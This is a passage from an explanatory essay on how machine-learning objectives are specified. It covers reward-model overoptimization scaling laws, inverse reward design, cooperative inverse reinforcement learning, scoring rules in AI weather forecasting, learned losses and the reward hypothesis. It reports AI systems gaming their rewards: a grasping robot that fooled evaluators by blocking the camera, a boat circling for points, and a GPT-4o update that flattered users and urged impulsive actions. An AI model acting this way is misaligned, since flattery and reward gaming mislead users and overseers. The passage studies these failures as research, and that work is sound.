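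In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before the true quality of its answers drops. Measuring true quality at every stage would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its scores as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

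They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, involves no further training of the language model: it writes n answers, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

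- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of n answers makes the very top-ranked answers n times as likely as before, which accounts for ln n. Lower-ranked answers gain less or become rarer, which accounts for the subtraction.

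To see the shape of the best-of-n curve, take a = 1 and b = 0.25. These values are only for illustration.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the peak comes at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here. Light optimisation, such as choosing among only six answers, gives three-quarters of the possible gain. Choosing among 24 million would leave the user no better off than taking the first answer, although the reward model would rate the chosen answer very highly. If a better reward model halved b, the peak would move to d = 4 and the score there would be 2.

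Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from a theory, but they did test the best-of-n formula. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it held in a later experiment with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Two of the findings cast doubt on common assumptions. First, for a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Second, a language model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, as expected of a model that starts out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. By Russell's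 argument, the more capable model should have done more damage to the true score. Two sizes are too few to settle the matter, and neither model was able to manipulate its reward deliberately.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model, in some later methods that adjust a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with the true score replaced by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. Length was one feature the models relied on, and smaller models relied on it more. Adding a correction for length to the objective did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

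### How much more data helps

If the reward model is wrong because it has seen too few comparisons, an obvious remedy is to collect more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the returns diminish very quickly. In their theory, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting model can't exceed

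σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln(1 + 2pM))

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and they reveal nothing about the rest. The best anyone can do is to pick the best of those 2M, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average.

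With p = 1, the most favourable case, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. Doubling the 3.9 limit would take about 8 trillion comparisons. The formula also suggests allowing a KL divergence of at most ln(1 + 2pM), because moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then used each one to select among up to 8,192 answers to new questions and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest reward model, a line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for a line in ln M and 57.1% for a line in M. The square root fit clearly better than ln M only for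 the larger reward models. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general result that quality improves only slightly with much more data. No people took part, so it is unclear whether human preferences behave in the same way.

### When the judge is mistaken

In these experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Human judgements may be wrong, even when a reward model predicts them perfectly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

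The problem appeared at the start of this research. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips could not see depth, so they approved the behaviour. More clips from the same camera would have reinforced the error. The researchers fixed it without changing the learning method, by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge distance.

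A much larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

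In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Within days it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

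Adding clicks to the reward can make it favour flattery over honesty, even if nobody decided that flattery is good. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the main reward and 0 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 1 on the main reward and 3 on clicks. If clicks have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer has the higher total, 2 to 1.6. If they have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 2.5 to 2.

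The checks before the release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

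OpenAI's diagnosis is good evidence that feedback from real users can mislead, because the company had strong reasons to want a different explanation. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

### Pictures, artificial judges and written rules

Developers can tune an image generator in the same way, by asking people to choose between two pictures made from the same description. This could fix the greyness that pixel error produces. If viewers prefer a red or a green scarf to a grey one, the grey scarf gets a lower score, however small its expected pixel error.

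But the reward model would also learn any other taste that the viewers share. Suppose that, of two otherwise equal pictures, they choose the more vivid one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then makes its reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. That fits the choices reasonably well, but if the model keeps raising the reward as pictures get more vivid, tuning will keep adding colour well past the point that the viewers had in mind. The image measure VSI shows that a measure can match people's ratings well and still make a poor loss.

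Human judgement is also slow. A person who spent one minute on each of Aouad and colleagues' 300,000 comparisons would need 5,000 hours. Researchers therefore often let a language model judge. Aouad and colleagues used their gold model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses GPT-4. This makes large experiments practical, but it adds another proxy between the system and the people it is for. If the judging model is biased towards long answers, both the training and the test may reward length.

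A developer can try to control such a judge by giving it a rubric, a written list of points to check. People can read a rubric, argue about it and correct it, which is much harder with the weights of a reward model. But a rubric, like a hand-designed loss, can omit something that matters. An answer to a medical question might satisfy every item and still contain a dangerous sentence that no item covers.

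A written rule also may not prevent a behaviour unless someone measures whether the system follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI considers compliance with it when choosing reward signals. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released an overly flattering update in April 2025, but the company's pre-release checks did not test for flattery, so the rule did not stop the release.

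### Reading the objective as evidence

The approaches so far are meant to produce a better objective. Another keeps the designer's imperfect objective but changes how the system uses it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They give King Midas as an early example of a wish that left something out.

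The main example in *Inverse Reward Design* is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She forgets that there might be lava, so the reward has no penalty for it when the robot encounters some.

Alice's reward gives lava no penalty, but she would have got exactly the same behaviour in her lava-free training area from a reward that did penalise it. So her choice is no evidence that lava is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a formula:

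P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

where β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the stated reward to the probability of each possible goal. Two goals that fit the training behaviour equally well keep whatever odds they had beforehand.

Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step loses 1. A shortcut takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps.

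| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| If lava is harmless | 6 | 2 |
| If lava costs 100 points | −94 | 2 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally chooses the shortcut. Uncertainty alone is not enough to change that. If the robot gives the second row a probability of 1%, the shortcut is still worth 5 points on average, and the detour becomes better only when that probability passes 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the path that does best in the worst case among a sample of plausible goals, which here is the detour.

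"Inverse Reward Design" tested a robot that inferred its goal from the reward it was given, using small grid maps. The training maps contained only dirt and grass around the target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. This robot avoided lava better than one that took its reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava in the test. One sensor read lava as the target, but the robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target. All the methods did worse in the hardest version, which first used a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, so lava could be labelled as a target.

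A robot following the worst-case rule avoids anything unfamiliar, even if it is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expected that asking the designer questions would work better than staying away. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer instead provides more information at the outset by writing a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as joint evidence about one goal. This was easier for the designers and gave better results than writing a single reward to suit every environment.

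### A game with one player in the dark

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already removed the stated objective altogether. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. The robot has to learn it by watching the person, who can choose actions that teach the robot.

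In one worked example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She acts first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gets only 1.00 from her own work, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

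Making staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. The two are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was simply doing her best for herself would misinterpret her choice, because she would then make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

A person who teaches well may therefore act differently from an expert who ignores the learner. The 2016 paper tested this in a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. Simulated demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the goal than efficient ones did. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of this game, in which the person can only state preferences.

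### Wrong assumptions about people, and the problem of scale

Both approaches need a model of how people make mistakes. The 2016 experiments varied how rational the robot expected the person to be. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from watching. If it expected perfect behaviour, many goals would have led to the same path, so the robot could not tell them apart. It did best when it expected the person to be roughly right.

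Random slips of this kind average out, but real errors often point in one direction. The same camera angle fooled all the evaluators of the grasping robot, and users who like flattery don't cancel one another out. If people choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, a million comparisons will shrink the system's uncertainty around the wrong value, a lead of 0.4 for flattery. The system then has no further reason to be careful or to ask. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes independent errors and leaves systematic ones to future work. It also predicts that the method will fail unless its list of possible goals includes something close to the true one.

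Inverse reward design also assumes that the stated reward leads to roughly the right behaviour in the training environment, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps this assumption. The assumption fails for OpenAI's boat, which circled for points in the same game it trained on. A robot that applied inverse reward design to the boat's reward would treat the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

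The other objection is the amount of computing needed to solve the game. An exact solution requires planning what the person would do under every goal she might have. With five possible actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, such plans for a single move. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person knows her own goal to reduce the computation by an exponential factor, and its method no longer requires her to be rational. This made it possible to solve problems with more goals and actions. Those problems are still much simpler than the one a language model faces, because its users want things that nobody could list. The lava experiments also had to solve a planning problem many times on a small grid.

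### A better proxy, or one that people can correct?

A sceptic can argue that a learned reward is just another proxy. Like a hand-written reward, it rises with the true goal at first and then diverges from it, and more data helps only slowly. Measurements by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues support this.

A learned reward can change while the system trains. When an agent finds an unwanted way to earn reward, people can see the behaviour and rate it lower, and the reward model adjusts. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting all the human comparisons at the start. In the tennis-like game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless identical rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no new comparisons to correct it. They concluded that people need to give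 feedback throughout training.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own curve. If developers retrain the reward model k times, and each round covers an equal share of the total distance d, the final true score rises by

b × d × ln k

because each round begins again on the steep early part of the curve. Four rounds instead of one add about 1.4 × b × d. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, neither of which they tested. Retraining also leaves the loss from random noise in the reward model where it was.

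Correction works only on faults that somebody notices. The researchers dealt with the grasping robot by adding lines that helped the evaluators judge depth, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, but only after it had reached the public. Judges may be much worse at spotting faults in a long proof or a large program. Language models missed much of the cheating in Zhong and colleagues' larger tasks. If a reward model learns from such verdicts, each new round can train it to reward better-hidden faults.

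The sceptic is right about what a learned reward is, but being able to correct it is a real advantage over a fixed formula wherever people can see the faults and undo them in time. That advantage also depends on people trusting what they see over the score. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the figures from user trials looked good.

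## Is there one objective that would serve every task?

People have to supply examples or comparisons for a discriminator or a reward model to learn each new task. A general objective would save that work, and researchers have looked for one in three ways. Some want a loss that scores a forecast of every possible outcome and so suits any kind of data. Others have built procedures that search for a good loss for any task. Others propose, more boldly, that a single number, the reward, can express any goal, and that maximising it is enough to produce intelligence.

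### Scoring a forecast instead of a guess

Squared error makes an uncertain pixel grey because the network has to return one value. If the network returns a probability for each possible value, as the colouring network did for its 313 bins, the loss can score those probabilities instead. Statisticians call such a loss a scoring rule. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

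The most common scoring rule is log loss, −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. For the earlier pixel, which was white in 40% of photographs:

| Forecast probability of white | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.984 |
| 0 | Infinite |

The honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, 0.673. Any excess over that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true odds and the forecast, which is zero only when the two agree, so the same result holds for any number of outcomes.

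Log loss gives no credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecast that put most of its probability on 20 may score no better than one that put it on 5. Log loss also needs an explicit probability for every outcome, which a system that produces sample pictures or weather maps may not provide. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) needs only samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

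Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over draws. The first term is the average miss, and the second gives credit for spread. For the same pixel:

| Forecast | Average miss | Credit for spread | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Always 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 with probability 0.6, 100 with probability 0.4 | 48 | 24 | 24 |

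If the forecast gives white a probability of q, the expected score is 100 × [(q − 0.4)² + 0.24], which is lowest when q is 0.4. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, use an equivalent definition that shows where the square comes from:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the bracketed term is 1 if the outcome was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the squared error between them over every threshold z. Squared error favours the mean, which is why it produced grey pixels when the network predicted brightness. The mean of a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, so when the network predicts probabilities instead, its expected error is lowest if it forecasts the true ones.

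The same square explains why it helps to combine forecasters who disagree, as *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) shows for weather models. If one forecaster gives white a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6, each has an expected CRPS of 28. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.4, which lowers the expected CRPS to 24.

Training has to estimate CRPS from a few draws. With only two draws, averaging |X − X′| over all pairs, including each draw paired with itself, halves the credit for spread. The best forecast for the pixel would then give white a probability of 30% instead of 40%. A corrected formula, called the fair CRPS, removes this bias, but if one of the two draws exactly equals the outcome, the terms cancel and the other draw can take any value without affecting the score. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) fixed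 this by mixing 95% of the fair formula with 5% of the ordinary one.

### What weather models gained

Weather forecasting is a good test of these ideas because the future is uncertain and forecasters soon learn what happened. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a network that learned from records of past weather and beat the best conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its developers trained it to minimize squared error, and its forecasts lose detail the further ahead they go.

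Meteorologists call the cause the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is wrong twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) works this out for a weather pattern shaped like a wave of height A. If the forecast shifts the wave by an angle δ, where 360° is a full wavelength, the average squared error is

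A² × (1 − cos δ)

Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, so a flat forecast scores better than a correctly shaped wave that is misplaced by more than a sixth of a wavelength. That threshold is about 33 km for a storm system with a wavelength of 200 km and more than 1,300 km for a planetary wave 8,000 km long. Training on squared error therefore keeps the large patterns and suppresses the small ones.

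The problem persists in *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), where networks trained on squared error to predict satellite images smooth them more at longer lead times, especially at scales below about 100 km. A designer can repair this by hand. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather* (2025) modifies squared error to preserve the strength of patterns, and gets sharp forecasts from a retrained GraphCast. But a single sharp forecast doesn't show how likely the alternatives are.

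Forecasting centres show alternative outcomes with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start slightly differently or include random disturbances. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, generates its ensemble with a diffusion model. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that the model outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the figure as 97.2%, and 99.8% for forecasts more than 36 hours ahead. As CSIRO's *AI weather models beat traditional forecasts* explains, each forecast in the ensemble keeps more detail, and users can still average them when they want one best estimate.

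Lang and colleagues at ECMWF trained a network directly on CRPS instead. Its forecasts showed no visible blurring ten days ahead, while an earlier ECMWF network trained on squared error lost fine detail. The CRPS-trained network beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20% for most upper-air variables.

FGN, Alet and colleagues' system, also trains on CRPS. It beat GenCast's CRPS on 99.9% of measures, by 6.5% on average. It predicted the paths of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, since FGN is also a larger model and combines four separately trained networks. A smaller version with one network still beat GenCast on nearly all measures.

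A well-calibrated forecast can serve people who want different things. Suppose a fruit grower must spend €1,000 to protect a crop worth €10,000 from frost. She should act whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%, while a neighbour whose protection costs the same but whose crop is worth less should wait for a higher chance. Both can use the same forecast. Autor and colleagues found this advantage in training first and weighting afterwards.

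### Right at every point and wrong overall

CRPS can be right at each place and miss how places go together. Suppose two neighbouring valleys each get either 0 or 10 mm of rain, with equal probability, and always get the same amount. One forecast knows this, and another treats the valleys as independent:

| Forecast | CRPS, added over the valleys | CRPS of their total rain | Log loss for the pair |
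|---|---|---|---|
| Valleys always match | 5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| Valleys independent | 5 | 6.25 | 1.39 |

The first column is the same for both forecasts. But if the river below floods when the total reaches 20 mm, the second forecast gives a 25% chance of a flood when the true chance is 50%. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) makes the general point that CRPS is strictly proper for a single value but not when added up over many places.

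FGN trains on this kind of sum, yet the values it forecasts for different places fit together well. When Alet and colleagues scored forecasts over whole regions, FGN beat GenCast by a mean of 8.7% on regional averages and 7.5% on regional maximums. They suspect the network's design is responsible. All the randomness in a forecast of 87 million values comes from just 32 random numbers, so the network can't easily vary one place without varying others. They add that this doesn't guarantee that the values will fit together, and some humidity maps showed a faint honeycomb pattern, perhaps because the design ties neighbouring places together too tightly.

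The point-by-point score did fail at finer scales. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) reports that a model with kilometre-scale detail produced incoherent weather maps when trained with this score, so the designers added a term that compares patterns at different wavelengths. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026) tests several such additions, including scores for maps smoothed over distances from 100 to 800 km and for differences between neighbouring points.

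People also still decide how much each variable counts. Lang and colleagues weighted the loss in proportion to air pressure, so an error at 50 hectopascals, high in the stratosphere, counted a twentieth as much as one near the ground. The network's stratospheric forecasts were worse than the physics-based ones, which they blame on this weighting. Setting a minimum weight of 0.2 did not fully fix the problem.

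### Why diffusion models don't blur

Diffusion models produce sharp pictures even though their developers train them on squared error, which seems to contradict everything so far about that loss. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) added random noise to real pictures and trained a network to predict the noise with the least squared error. Subtracting that prediction gives an estimate of the clean picture, which is again an average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy one.

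The program never shows anyone the first average. It starts from pure noise, moves a little way towards the network's estimate, and asks for a new estimate at a slightly lower noise level. As the noise falls, fewer originals fit what remains. Suppose the black-or-white pixel currently reads 70:

| Typical size of the noise | Estimate with the least squared error |
|---|---|
| 200 | 41 |
| 50 | 60 |
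| 20 | 99 |

With heavy noise, a reading of 70 provides almost no information about the original, so the estimate stays close to 40. With light noise, the same reading means the original was almost certainly white. Other starting points drift towards black, and about 60% of them end there if the estimates are accurate and the steps are small. The average is the right answer at each step because it shows which way to move.

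So the same loss can lead to blurry or sharp results, depending on how a program uses the network's output. Lin and colleagues' one-step generator was blurry after training on squared error because it had to produce its output in a single step. Using more steps takes longer. FGN makes a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, mainly because it runs the network once for each time step, while GenCast runs it many times.

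### Predicting the next word

A language model begins its training by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss is log loss. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the losses for the individual words add up to the log loss for the entire text. Predicting one word at a time therefore still captures how the words depend on each other. In the two-valley example, such a model would forecast the first valley's weather and then, given that it was wet, assign the second valley a 100% chance of rain.

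The objective proved useful for many tasks because text contains examples of them. Some web pages give a sentence in two languages, and others follow a long post with a short summary. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model called GPT-2 on millions of web pages, and got it to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:", online shorthand for "too long; didn't read". The summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article. A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a model more than a hundred times larger could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

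Next-token prediction comes closer than anything else to one loss for every task, but some of the specification now happens outside the loss. The user has to describe the task in the prompt, and developers add further training with reward models because a likely continuation of a question may be another question rather than a helpful answer.

### Losses found by search

A different route to generality is to let a computer find the loss. Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, did this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a small network M with weights φ supplies the loss, and an ordinary training step adjusts the weights θ of the model that has to do the task:

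θ_new = θ − α × slope of M(y, f(x; θ))

where α sets the size of the step. The outer loop measures how well the adjusted model performs on a task loss, such as squared error, and changes φ so that the next inner step will do better.

Suppose the model is a single number θ, which starts at 0 and should reach 10. If the loss is φ × (10 − θ)² and α is 0.01, one inner step takes θ to 0.2φ. The outer loop then raises φ to lower the outer loss, (10 − 0.2φ)², until φ reaches 50 and a single step takes θ to 10. The search has found a loss that trains the model faster, but the outer loss still supplied the target.

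In tests on simulated robots, models trained with the searched loss needed about a fifth as many trials as a standard reinforcement-learning method to reach 80% of full performance. The loss also worked on networks with different numbers of layers and on targets in a region where it had never been used. These were small problems, such as moving a point or a two-jointed arm to a target.

The outer loop can use knowledge that won't be available later. In one test, a model had to recover the frequency of a wave. Squared error has many local optima on this task, so training often got stuck. Bechtle and colleagues gave the outer loop the true frequencies during the search, and it found a loss with a single valley that led to the right frequency. A similar trick helped a simulated car that had to roll backwards before it could climb a hill. In both cases, people put what they knew would help into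 the outer loss.

For the black-or-white pixel, a perfect search with squared error in the outer loop would find a loss that reaches 40 sooner.

The outer measure needn't be a smooth formula, so designers can use the score they care about. Streeter notes that image classifiers usually train on log loss, although people judge them by the share of labels they get right. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose there are two possible labels, and one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on each of three pictures. It gets all three right, with an average log loss of 0.67. Another gives the correct labels 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, so it gets one wrong, but its average log loss is only 0.31.

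Streeter (2019), in *Learning Effective Loss Functions Efficiently*, searches for the loss whose minimum gives the best score on held-out data. He warns that the loss that best predicts this score for the models already trained may itself be minimized by a model that scores badly. Image measures such as VSI had the same problem. His method therefore first requires the loss to rank the best known model top, and only then to predict the scores well. Finding the best loss is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, but his method tuned a loss with several adjustable weights far faster than the alternatives he tried.

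A loss found by search may also lack properties that a hand-designed one had. Gonzalez, Kant and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Evolving GAN Formulations for Higher Quality Image Synthesis*, describe an earlier loss called Baikal, which a program evolved to improve accuracy. It rises steeply when a network is almost certain of the right label, which discourages overconfidence. This helped accuracy, but such a loss isn't a proper scoring rule, because a network with good reason to be certain would score better by reporting doubt. For GANs, they evolved separate losses for the generator and the discriminator, and selected them by two measures of image quality that people had chosen.

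*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports the largest result of this kind. They searched for the whole rule by which an agent learns. A network takes in the agent's past actions, predictions and rewards, and produces targets for its future actions and predictions. The agent updates towards those targets, and the outer loop changes the rule to increase the reward that agents receive. Some of the predictions had no meaning fixed in advance, so the search could also determine what the agent learned to predict. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the human-designed rules on those games and did well on other games not used in the search.

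This is strong evidence that a computer can design an agent's learning rule better than experts can. But what the agent learned to do still depended on each game's score. If such a rule trained OpenAI's boat on the CoastRunners score, we should expect the boat to learn more quickly to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

Raymond (2025) writes in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* that when a loss misrepresents the goal, "the fault is ours for badly specifying the goal". He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible tasks. Real tasks are far from a random sample of all possible ones, so one loss can still work well for most of what people want. But the search for a loss has to specialise in a family of tasks that someone chooses.

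Zhang (2021), in *Problem Learning*, observes that people still define the problems that systems with automatically learned losses solve. He proposes that machines should learn to find worthwhile problems themselves, and that these problems must be valid and ethical. A machine would need a standard for judging whether a problem is valid and ethical, and specifying that standard is at least as hard as specifying an ordinary goal.

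### Is reward enough?

One candidate from reinforcement learning is total reward. The reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton, holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further, claiming that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, and deal with rivals. On this view, each ability develops because it helps to raise the total, so it needs no objective of its own.

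"Reward Is Enough" (Silver et al., 2021) argues that even a very simple reward might be enough to produce a wide range of abilities. Suppose an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect many pebbles, it might need to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or set up a company. The paper does not prove this claim, and it gives little detail on how long such learning would take.

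Even if the argument is right, it doesn't solve the King Midas problem. An agent that builds a company to gather pebbles may be highly intelligent and still gather more pebbles than most people want.

Some goals can't be expressed as a simple reward. Suppose a robot passes the same two junctions every day, whichever way it turns, and its owner wants it to turn left at both or right at both. A reward that depends only on the junction and the turn consists of four numbers. The routes left-left and right-right together use each number once, and so do left-right and right-left. The two pairs therefore earn the same total, so the two routes she wants can't both earn more than the two she doesn't. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that several ways of describing a task allow tasks that no such reward can express, and give methods for telling when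 a suitable reward exists.

Letting the reward depend on the robot's previous turn would solve this case, so the result limits only one kind of reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Among other things, these preferences must be consistent and never treat one outcome as infinitely more important than another.

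In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to using a single number as the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point per room and loses 10 for each vase it breaks. It scores higher by breaking a vase whenever that lets it clean 11 more rooms, although its owner may not accept that exchange. They recommend giving an agent a separate reward for each thing people care about, partly because agents that maximise one total may behave unsafely. Defenders of a single reward can answer that the penalty for a broken vase was too small, and that any choice between rooms and vases implies some rate of exchange. The second point is true of a single choice. Separate rewards still make the exchange easier to see and to change later, but they don't help with something that nobody listed.

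### Faithful to the data, wrong for the user

Even a perfect general objective would be only as good as the data, outer measure or reward that someone gave it. This can matter a lot for language models, whose objective is honest prediction. If many web pages credit a remark to Einstein that he never made, the model with the lowest log loss repeats the mistake as often as the pages do.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models would state falsehoods even after training on text without errors. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person whom the training text hardly mentions. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss gives each date a probability of about 1/365, but when the model draws one date from it, the answer is wrong 364 times out of 365. Text that mentions a birthday nearly always gives a date, so if the model put half its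 probability on "I don't know", its log loss on such text would rise by ln 2, or 0.69.

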